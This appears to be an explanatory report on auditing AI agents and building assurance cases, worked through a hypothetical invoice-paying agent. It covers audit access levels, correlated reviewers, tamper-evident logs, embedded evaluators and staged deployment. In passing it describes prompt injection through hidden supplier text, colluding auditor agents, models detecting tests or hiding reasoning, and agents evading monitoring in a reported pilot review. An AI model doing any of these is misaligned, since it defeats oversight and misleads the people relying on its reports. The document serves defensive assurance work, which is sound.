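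*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The table applies them to the invoice agent and adds on-site work, which can include any of the other kinds.

| Access | What the reviewer can do | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see the outputs | The agent did or didn't pay a false account in these tests |
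| Grey-box | Also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | How likely the model was to choose the payment |
| White-box | Inspect and retrain the whole model | Whether stronger attacks work, and whether an unwanted ability is only dormant |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, settings, training data and earlier test results | Whether the company left out bad results, and which shortcuts its developers took |
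| On-site | Work on the company's machines and interview its staff | Whether people follow the written procedures |

With black-box access, a reviewer can prove that a fault exists but can't rule out faults she didn't trigger. She also can't examine the system's parts separately, so if the agent doesn't pay an unregistered account, she can't tell whether the model detected the fraud or the payment software blocked the payment. And a developer who knows the tests can correct the agent's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

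White-box access makes attacks more efficient because the reviewer's software can calculate how a change to the input would move the model towards a harmful output, instead of guessing. Attacks developed with this access to one model can also work on models the attacker can't inspect. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, were first built on open ones. White-box access also lets researchers study what a model represents internally, but their methods for doing so are still imperfect.

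In *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), a reply to Casper and colleagues, the algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil argues that auditors should establish whether a system harms people and leave engineers to find out why. She tests systems on all the historical data she can get, which shows how they treated real people. This works well for a system with years of past decisions, such as a hiring tool, but less well for an agent that changed last week or a fraud nobody has tried yet. Her method also requires the company's records, so she has more access than someone who can only send inputs and read outputs.

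*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because it provides evidence about the specific system under review. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access.

The invoice company can't give the reviewer white-box access to its model, which belongs to an outside supplier, but it can let the reviewer inspect its own orchestration software, credentials and payment rules. For this agent, that is probably more useful than white-box access, because the payment rules limit the loss whatever the model does.

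### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit supports. Their cost figures are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with black-box access and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
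| AAL-2 | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas that the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
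| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden projects | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to follow by the middle of the year. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would gain from more auditing. That is a reason to check their recommendations carefully, but the table also sets out what each kind of audit would miss.

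The paper warns that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead readers about the company. For example, the auditor may have tested a well-behaved public product but not a riskier internal version. The invoice company could make a similar mistake if it uses a customised version of its model supplier's main product but relies on a favourable audit of the standard version. The paper covers only developers, but it adds that an audit of a business built on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

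### Reviewers who miss the same faults

A reviewer with no financial interest can still make the same mistake as the agent. Suppose an outside firm checks the company's payments with its own AI tool, which runs on the same model as the invoice agent. Hidden text that deceives the agent may also deceive the tool.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, measure this problem with a formula from survey statistics. If *n* reviewers are equally likely to miss a fault, and ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' misses, then:

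> effective independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between reviewers' misses is 0, nine reviewers count as nine independent ones. If ρ is 1, they all miss the same faults and count as one. At 0.44, nine reviewers count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two, and a hundred would count as only 2.2.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the correlation of 0.44 from Guneet Kohli's finding that nine AI judges from seven model families together counted for roughly two independent votes. Kohli's judges rated generated text rather than auditing anything, so the correlation may be different for invoice checks.

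The company can estimate the correlation between its own invoice agent's misses and its reviewing tool's. Suppose it gives both of them the same 500 invoices with known faults, and each misses 50. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about five of the same invoices (10% of 10% of 500). If they both miss 25, the correlation is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.44, and the tool catches only 25 of the 50 that the agent missed.

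Using different components reduces the correlation between failures but may not remove it, because some cases are hard for everyone. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported that 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

### Three grades for one audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander give each audit a grade from 0 to 3 on three questions.

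| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | Which components do auditor and system share? | Who could alter the evidence undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The company or its software provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | Only a provider that invents a record before anyone signs it |
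| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who breaks the hardware protection |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If the company hires an outside firm (grade 2) that uses the agent's own model and tools (grade 0) and reads the accounting supplier's ordinary logs (grade 1), the audit gets 0. If a supplier refuses to reveal which model it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1, however different the products look.

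The authors defend the lowest-grade rule by arguing that an attacker needs only one weak point. For example, altered records can mislead even an honest auditor with excellent tools. But the rule assumes that a 2 for control is as good as a 2 for evidence, which nobody has shown.

### What the modelled detection rates mean

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits would catch and report a fault that the agent had missed. For a procurement agent much like the invoice agent, they compare an internal audit that uses a second agent from the same model family and ordinary logs with an external audit that uses separate components and attested records, whose origin the hardware helps to prove.

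| Fault | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a supplier's note suppresses a warning | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice has a changed payee | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| A member of staff rewrites the log | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly cooperate | 0% | 77.3% |

These figures all come from values that the authors chose, not from a real audit. The authors assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, which leaves it a 9.9% chance of catching a fault that the first agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which reduces the 9.9% to 5.9% (0.099 × 0.6). The zeros follow from their assumption that ordinary logs can't reveal those two faults.

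With other plausible values for the same two assumptions, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. Assuming that separate components achieve less lowers the external audit's worst result from 77.3% to 45.8%. The model leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, so 5.9% isn't an estimate of how well an internal audit department performs. It also ignores false alarms, so a tool that flagged every invoice would score very well.

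The comparison between audits is more useful than the percentages themselves. An outside firm that uses the agent's model family detects 8.9% of the hardest faults, while an internal team with separate components and attested records detects 51.6%. Both numbers come from the same assumptions, but the comparison supports a sensible suspicion that hiring an outside firm helps little if its tools fail in the same way as the agent.

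This result also shows a weakness in the lowest-grade rule. The internal team has an overall grade of only 1 but detects more than an audit graded 2 on all three questions, which detects 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They acknowledge their own interest in the assurance market and propose a study with planted faults to test the model.

### Records that nobody can secretly change

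A reviewer with full access can still reach the wrong conclusion if someone has altered the records. Signed logs and an outside witness make later changes detectable:

1. The software that carries out each tool call signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
2. At regular intervals, the software computes a short code from all the records so far. Changing or deleting any record would change the code.
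3. It sends the code to a witness outside the company's control, such as the auditor.
4. The reviewer later recomputes the code from the log and compares it with the witness's copy.

This procedure doesn't stop a software provider from signing an invented record. Hardware attestation addresses that problem. The software runs in a protected part of the processor, and the hardware issues a signed statement that identifies the code running there. The key for signing records stays inside the protected area, so a valid signature shows that the record came from that code, though not that the code behaved correctly. The protection fails if an attacker breaks into the hardware.

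Even a genuine, unaltered record can be incomplete. The old script made the £4,900 payment without going through the agent, so the agent's log could have been signed, witnessed and attested and still not have included the payment.

Ghanem and Al-Bander report that Certisyn, a company that keeps verified records of public web addresses, had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it was set to read. A signature on such a record would be valid even though the record covered only the beginning of the page.

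They recommend that every important record show whether the reading finished, what it covers, and what it leaves out and why. For the invoice agent, the record might cover "all 940 payments the agent submitted on Tuesday, excluding payments that staff made by hand". The reviewer would then know to look for the manual payments elsewhere. She should still compare the log with the bank's record, since the description could be wrong too.

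### AI tools as auditors

An AI tool can read all 1,000 of a day's invoices, whereas a human auditor might sample 25. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, covers such tools in company audits. It sorts the risks to audit quality into three groups, which would also apply to a review of the invoice agent:

- The output is wrong. For example, the tool invents a delivery note.
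- The output is right, but someone misuses it. An auditor reads "no exceptions found" as proof that there were no errors.
- The audit method is inadequate even when the tool works. The firm lets a summary replace a check that auditing standards require.

The FRC describes a tool that evaluates controls one by one and then combines the results. It has no instruction to look for shared weaknesses, so it may overstate how well the controls work together. It could make this mistake with the invoice company's account check, clerk and monitor if all three relied on the same supplier register.

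An agent can stray from its task during a long audit, because compressing earlier text may introduce small wording changes that alter its original instructions. The FRC counts human decisions at set points among the inputs that can go wrong, because the person may lack technical knowledge or trust the computer too readily.

Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI tools gather evidence, but a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion would have to issue it. That person needs a way to judge the tool, so the company can plant known faults among correct invoices and count how many the tool misses and how many false alarms it raises.

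### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can follow a model through training, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluation on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI.

Six days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they evaluate. It also rules out any payment that depends on the findings.

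On the same day, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership with the consultancy in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. That appears to break the letter's condition on other business. Accenture may still do careful work, but an evaluator without those ties should check its most important findings.

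Control over publication was also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both AI companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve the full text but does redact confidential information. Because a company with the right to approve a report can also block it, readers need to know whether a new firm's report needed approval.

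On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the assessors chosen but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because they don't get employee-level access.

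Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

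### Confidentiality, scarce skills and cost

AI companies have good reason to worry about leaks, because a stolen model could help criminals as well as competitors. Casper and colleagues suggest that reviewers work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, so that the model never leaves. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. They add that developers already accept a similar risk from employees, whom rivals regularly try to recruit.

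Some precautions would weaken the review. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion is having company staff observe embedded evaluators as they work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies not observe tests, because a company that watches them can prepare for the next round. Staff could instead inspect what the evaluators take out of the room. The report should list anything the reviewer requested but the company withheld.

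Another measure would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but few people are qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people specialized full-time in frontier AI safety evaluation in late 2025. Many experts in the field also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar these shareholders from leading an audit of a company whose shares they hold directly, but would let them contribute if they disclose their holdings.

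Auditor capture is harder to avoid when there are few developers, because an evaluator who loses access to one has few others to study. Legal rights of access would make evaluators less dependent on developers' permission. Until those rights exist, developers can employ several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends.

The invoice company needs far less than a million-dollar audit. Suppose an outside tester charges £1,200 a day and spends ten days on the payment software, the credentials and the stop procedure. The £12,000 bill would be less than three fraudulent payments at the agent's limit. Internal staff can do the routine checks between the tester's visits, as long as they use different tools from the agent.

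## How does the evidence become a decision to deploy?

The invoice company now has an architecture review, records of its control tests, results from 3,000 test invoices with no wrongful payments, and a report from an outside tester. It still has to decide whether to let the agent pay real suppliers, and an assurance case connects the evidence to that decision.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Someone therefore has to say how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge whether the evidence is good enough. That paper covers companies that develop the most capable models, not those that build products on them, but the invoice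 company can use the same structure.

### The parts of a case

- A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the agent pays only accounts in the supplier register".
- Evidence is a record that others can examine, such as the accounting software's log of refused payments.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- The context states where the claim applies, including the version of the agent and the kinds of invoice it handles.
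- A defeater is a stated reason why the argument might fail.

A defeater can apply to any step of the argument. If a supplier reports that it received the same payment twice, the claim itself may be false. If the agent could edit the test log, the evidence is doubtful. If the tests used only last year's invoices, the results may all be accurate but provide little evidence of how the agent will handle invoices from a new group of suppliers. Reviewers can easily miss this last kind of defeater because they will find nothing wrong in any of the documents.

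The people who write the case can answer a defeater with more evidence or narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies. If they can do neither, they leave the defeater open and show it to the person who decides whether to deploy.

### A case for the invoice agent

Suppose the finance director will accept up to £15,000 a month in wrongful payments. The agent handles 1,000 invoices on each of 21 working days, and the average invoice is £600. The claim is:

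> In any month, the agent's mistakes will cause no more than £15,000 in wrongful payments.

The context limits this claim to the current version of the agent and to invoices in pounds from registered suppliers. It also excludes deliberate attacks, which need a separate claim. The stop drill showed that a thief with the agent's credential could have taken £650,000 before the payments ended. Even if the case about mistakes is strong, the company can't deploy the agent until it has repaired the stop procedure and passed a new drill.

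| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can't choose the account | The design review found that the payment tool takes it from the register, and the software refused test payments to other accounts |
| The agent can't pay more than the goods are worth | The accounting software refused duplicate invoices and overcharges in control tests |
| The agent rarely makes the mistakes that remain, such as accepting an improper fee | It made no wrongful payment on 3,000 test invoices, which puts the 95% upper bound at 0.1%, or one a day |
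| One wrongful payment a day stays within the limit | At £600 each, 21 payments cost £12,600 |

The reviewer then tries to break the argument:

| Defeater | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The register contains a wrong account | A second clerk phones the supplier before any change, and an auditor has checked a sample of changes | Answered |
| The test invoices were unusually easy | The tester drew them at random from the past year | Answered |
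| The scoring rule misses improper fees | The rule failed a script that pays every invoice, including those with planted fees | Answered |
| The mistakes fall on large invoices | None | Open |

The open defeater undermines the last step of the argument. The tests put an upper bound on how often the agent makes a mistake, but not on how much each mistake costs. Large invoices often have more lines, so they have more places to hide an improper fee. If the one wrongful payment a day were always for £5,000, the company would lose £105,000 a month, seven times the limit.

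### From the gap to a decision

The finance director has at least five options. In the table, 800 of the day's invoices are for £700 or less, and a clerk takes four minutes to check an invoice.

| Decision | Effect | Clerks' work per day |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent can't cause a loss | 67 hours |
| Lower the payment limit to £700 | One wrongful payment a day costs at most £14,700 a month | 13 hours |
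| Require approval for every payment | Clerks can catch mistakes, if they have time to look | 67 hours |
| Run the agent in parallel without authority | The company learns how the agent handles large invoices without risking money | 67 hours |
| Release in stages | The agent's authority grows as the evidence does | Falls over time |

The £700 limit follows from the tests. About 2,400 of the 3,000 test invoices were for £700 or less, and the agent handled them all correctly. That puts an upper bound of 0.125% on the rate of wrongful payments, or one a day among 800 invoices. The company doesn't need to know which invoices the agent gets wrong, because the accounting software caps the cost of each error.

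Refusing to deploy is the right choice when the company can't cap the loss or stop the agent. The invoice company is in that position until it passes the stop drill. Requiring approval for everything saves little work, and clerks who approve 1,000 mostly correct payments a day may stop reading them.

### Releasing authority in stages

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to give agents more autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. It also recommended explicit limits on what an agent may plan and carry out by itself, and a way to reverse its actions where necessary.

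Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, give this idea a more exact form. Their survey covers agents that run computer networks and cloud services. They describe each level of autonomy, *k*, as:

> *A*ₖ = (read toolsₖ, write toolsₖ, gatesₖ)

Read tools retrieve information, write tools change things, and gates are checks that the agent can't bypass. Bilal and colleagues also separate the power to propose a change from the power to carry it out. For each level, an "operational assurance contract" specifies the permitted tools, the evidence required, the gates, the agent's budget, the rollout and rollback duties, and the records to keep.

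For the invoice agent, a shortened contract might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parallel run | Read invoices and propose payments | Architecture review with no serious finding open | The agent has no payment credential |
| 2. Small payments | Pay up to £700 and propose the rest | A month's parallel run, a passed stop drill and the case above | The accounting software refuses larger payments without a clerk |
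| 3. Full authority | Pay up to £5,000 | Three months at stage 2 within the limit | The same, at £5,000 |

Stage 2 should produce the evidence that stage 3 needs. Each day, clerks decide on the 200 larger invoices while the agent records what it would have done, and they recheck 100 of its small payments, chosen at random. After 63 working days, the company has 12,600 decisions on larger invoices and 6,300 on small ones. If it finds no mistakes, the upper bounds are about one wrongful large payment and eight wrongful small ones a month, which would cost at most £5,000 and £5,600. The total of £10,600 would be within the limit, so the company could answer the open defeater.

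This works only if the clerks would notice a mistake, so the company should plant some improper fees among the larger invoices and count how many the clerks find.

Few operators seem to have this kind of evidence yet. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 records and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but it became much less complete as agents moved towards changing systems. They also warn that a control proven in older software won't necessarily work with a language-model agent.

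### Who accepts the remaining risk

The person who accepts the residual risk should have the authority to stop the agent and answer for the money it loses. In the invoice company, that is the finance director. The engineers want to launch, and the reviewer's job is to report what she found, so neither should sign. The acceptance can be short:

> I accept up to £15,000 a month in wrongful payments from version 12 of the invoice agent, at stage 2, for three months. I have read the open defeater about large invoices.

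A temporary permission may continue by default unless an expiry date makes the company decide again. The finance director can accept losses on behalf of the company, but not on behalf of suppliers whose valid invoices the agent rejects. The company should tell suppliers that an agent handles their invoices and give them a person to call.

The acceptance also needs conditions that withdraw permission. The agent returns to stage 1 if:

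- wrongful payments exceed £5,000 in a week
- any payment gets past a gate
- the bank's record contains a payment from the agent's credential that nobody can explain
- a stop drill fails.

The weekly figure is well below the monthly limit because the company has no room left to respond once losses reach £15,000. Any clerk on duty should be able to withdraw permission, but only the finance director should be able to restore it. Changes to the model or its tools can also end the permission, and these changes need their own rules for reassessment.

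### What driverless cars can teach

Developers of driverless cars have worked with safety cases for longer. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to build a safety case and have someone independent assess it. The safety engineer Phil Koopman led the drafting. The standard gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the case must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark for the vehicle. It also requires developers to attach measurements to their claims, so that they can use data from the road to detect when a claim has become false.

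Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- The vehicle is proficient, meaning that it drives safely when everything works.
- It is fail-safe when something breaks.
- The company keeps improving it by finding and resolving safety problems.
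- It is resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company itself is trustworthy.

An invoice company could adopt most of this list. So far, its tests mainly cover proficiency and its drills cover failure. Software teams may be least familiar with the claim about the company itself, but a dishonest or careless operator could undermine all the other claims.

Aurora's public framework lists claims but not the test results that support them. An outsider can check whether the claims leave out an important hazard, but only an auditor with access to the evidence can judge whether they are true. A buyer who hears that a safety case has been audited should ask whether the auditor examined the evidence or only the procedure for writing the case.

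Aurora's launch also showed that a finished safety case doesn't settle the decision for everyone who shares the risk. The company began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, although Aurora maintained that the truck didn't need one.

Some parts of the method transfer to agents more easily than others. Developers can define the currencies, suppliers and amounts an invoice agent will handle as precisely as the roads, weather and speeds covered by a car's case. They can also test an agent in parallel more cheaply than a car, and accounting software can cap a financial loss, whereas no software can cap the harm from a collision. But few companies know how often their clerks pay the wrong amount, so they lack the kind of baseline a car developer has in the crash rate of human drivers.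 A carmaker also controls most changes to its vehicle, while an outside supplier may replace the invoice agent's model. Fraudsters can also study an agent to find the conditions in which it fails, a problem that hazards such as rain don't pose for a car.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed to require them earlier, during training. It had paused training of its most capable models that month after one reached the internet through a configuration error.

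OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In such a run, a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

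*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu (卜) on the guidelines, describes three technical layers that each case should cover. The last column of the table adds a possible defeater for each layer.

| Layer | What the guidelines ask for | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, which teaches the model to act as intended | Agents and people repair training tasks that reward cheating, and check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test | The model recognises tests without revealing it |
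| Containment | Several layers of isolation, repeated red teaming, and records that nobody can alter | The model finds a flaw that the red team missed |
| Monitoring | Software that catches known kinds of misbehaviour, with an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | The model misbehaves in a new way |

The proposal also calls for a colleague outside the group that wrote the case to write a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its procedure for pausing every run that depends on the case. Auditors should get enough access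 to check whether the case holds.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The invoice company therefore couldn't decide from a completed training case alone whether to let an agent built on that model pay suppliers.

### Adoption and criticism

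OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, three days after it published the proposal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had blocked internet access, used teams of agents to attack its own defences, and fixed the new flaws they found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but this wording leaves open how often either body will do so.

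Outside researchers have found a defeater for the monitoring layer. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research discovered that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. An assurance case could record that answer, but the defeater should stay open until someone tests the fixes.

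Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. OpenAI agrees with them that preserving the ability to monitor models requires a commitment from the whole industry, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

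The outside assessments that began in November are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. Mowshowitz lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

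The second and third of these four supports depend partly on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning and make sabotage look like an ordinary mistake, tests and internal records might both appear clean. Apollo can say when OpenAI's redactions limit a reader's ability to judge its conclusions. Another assessor, Transluce, will receive some of the safety case documentation during a six-week review. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessors' projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which a reader would need to know to trust the written procedures.

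Mowshowitz was more positive about the original proposal. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he says that fully adopting it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, though he doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well as to senior managers. He also worries about relying on lists of risks, which can leave out the one that matters.

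Mowshowitz's most practical suggestion is to count an attempt as an incident even if a control blocks it or the model gives up. By that rule, it is an incident if the invoice agent tries to pay an unregistered account and the software refuses. The company has lost nothing, but only one control kept the agent's mistake from causing a loss.

OpenAI has since proposed applying a similar rule across the industry. In a post reported on 1 December, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability level. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman did not specify how the rule would be enforced. They proposed basing the levels partly on how well a model predicts text, though OpenAI's chief scientist admits this measure is hard to compare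 between companies.

### The Nimrod and the danger of arguing for safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The year before, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had completed a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

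The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that that case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ approved the work without properly checking it.

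Leveson, who created STPA, argues that safety cases invite this kind of failure. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest (confirmation bias), so she recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod supports her argument, but it is one case that also involved poor management and missed deadlines, so it can't show how often safety cases fail or whether the aircraft would have been safer without one.

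Defenders of safety cases reply that explicit defeaters and independent challenge give someone the job Leveson describes. The Nimrod safety case suggests that neither works automatically. It had an adviser to challenge it, and its open hazards were in effect unanswered defeaters, but nobody with the power to stop the process insisted on answers. The invoice company should therefore require the finance director to read the open defeaters before she signs, and the reviewer to record which evidence she checked herself.

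Some experimental evidence supports the reply. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposite findings. Participants told to be fair and unbiased still judged the study that agreed with them more favourably. This bias largely disappeared among those told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite. Writing a defeater requires a similar effort. But the participants were students with opinions about a public issue, and engineers with a launch date may respond differently.

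Evidence from engineering is less direct. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a study for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, draws on published work and interviews with practitioners about the benefits of assurance cases. Practitioners' experience can show that people find assurance cases useful, but it can't isolate the effect of defeaters. A better test would be to plant the same flaws in several copies of a case, ask half the reviewers to write defeaters and the other half to check the case as usual, and compare how many flaws each group finds.

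## How is assurance kept valid after deployment?

The finance director accepted the risk of version 12 of the invoice agent, and every test result in the assurance case is for that version. Suppose the agent did well at stage 2 and now pays invoices of up to £5,000 by itself. Since then, its supplier has released a newer model, a manager wants the agent to search the web for missing delivery notes, and fraudsters have had months to study its replies. Each change gives the company less reason to rely on the test results, even though they are still accurate for version 12.

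The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) warns departments that an AI system has no "final version" to validate against. It says that new data, model updates and changes in how people use a system can create new risks, and it asks teams to monitor live services continuously. But it says only that teams should reassess "as required". A team with a deadline may never decide that a reassessment is required, so the company should specify in advance which events trigger one.

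### What each change invalidates

| Trigger | Earlier evidence that no longer counts | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Task tests, red-team results and the error rate in live use | Tests of limits in the accounting software |
| New tool, such as web search | The architecture review and the prompt injection tests | Tests of payment limits, if the tool can't reach the payment software |
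| Wider permission, such as a £10,000 limit | The calculation of the worst loss, and the director's acceptance of it | The error rate on invoices below the old limit |
| New data source, such as scanned paper invoices | Error rates that assume the old mix of invoices | Results for the old kinds of invoice |
| New user group, such as clerks in another office | The share of planted errors that clerks catch | Controls that don't depend on a person |
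| Incident | Tests of the control that failed, and of any control that shares a component with it | The rest, once someone has confirmed that the incident didn't affect it |

The company can apply this table quickly if each piece of evidence in the assurance case lists the components it depends on. When an engineer proposes a new model, a search for "model" then finds every test to repeat.

A supplier can replace the agent's model without telling the company. To detect this, the company can run the same 200 test invoices every night and compare the agent's decisions with the previous night's. If about three decisions normally differ and one night 20 do, someone should call the supplier. Small changes can also add up. Engineers might edit the agent's instructions every week even if no single edit seems to need a review, so the company could repeat the full set of tests after every tenth edit.

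### From an indicator to a decision

The accounting software refuses any payment that would take the total on an order above the value of the goods received. It normally refuses about two of the agent's payments a day. The company could use that number as follows:

1. **Indicator.** On Wednesday the software refuses nine payments.
2. **Threshold.** The company has agreed to investigate six or more in a day.
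3. **Investigation.** A clerk finds that seven of the nine came from one supplier with a new invoice layout. The agent was reading the tax line as a second invoice.
4. **Revised estimate.** She checks the supplier's other invoices since the change and finds two extra payments that went through, because those orders had goods that nobody had yet billed. The software therefore caught seven of nine such mistakes.
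5. **Changed authority.** The agent must send this supplier's invoices to a clerk until engineers have fixed the fault.
6. **Updated assurance case.** The reviewer adds a defeater, "the agent misreads new layouts", and a test for it.

Refused payments are a leading indicator, because they can reveal a problem before it costs much. A count of wrongful payments measures harm directly, but it responds slowly when harm is rare. If the agent's average rose from one wrongful payment a month to two, the company would still have a 41% chance of seeing one or none in the following month.

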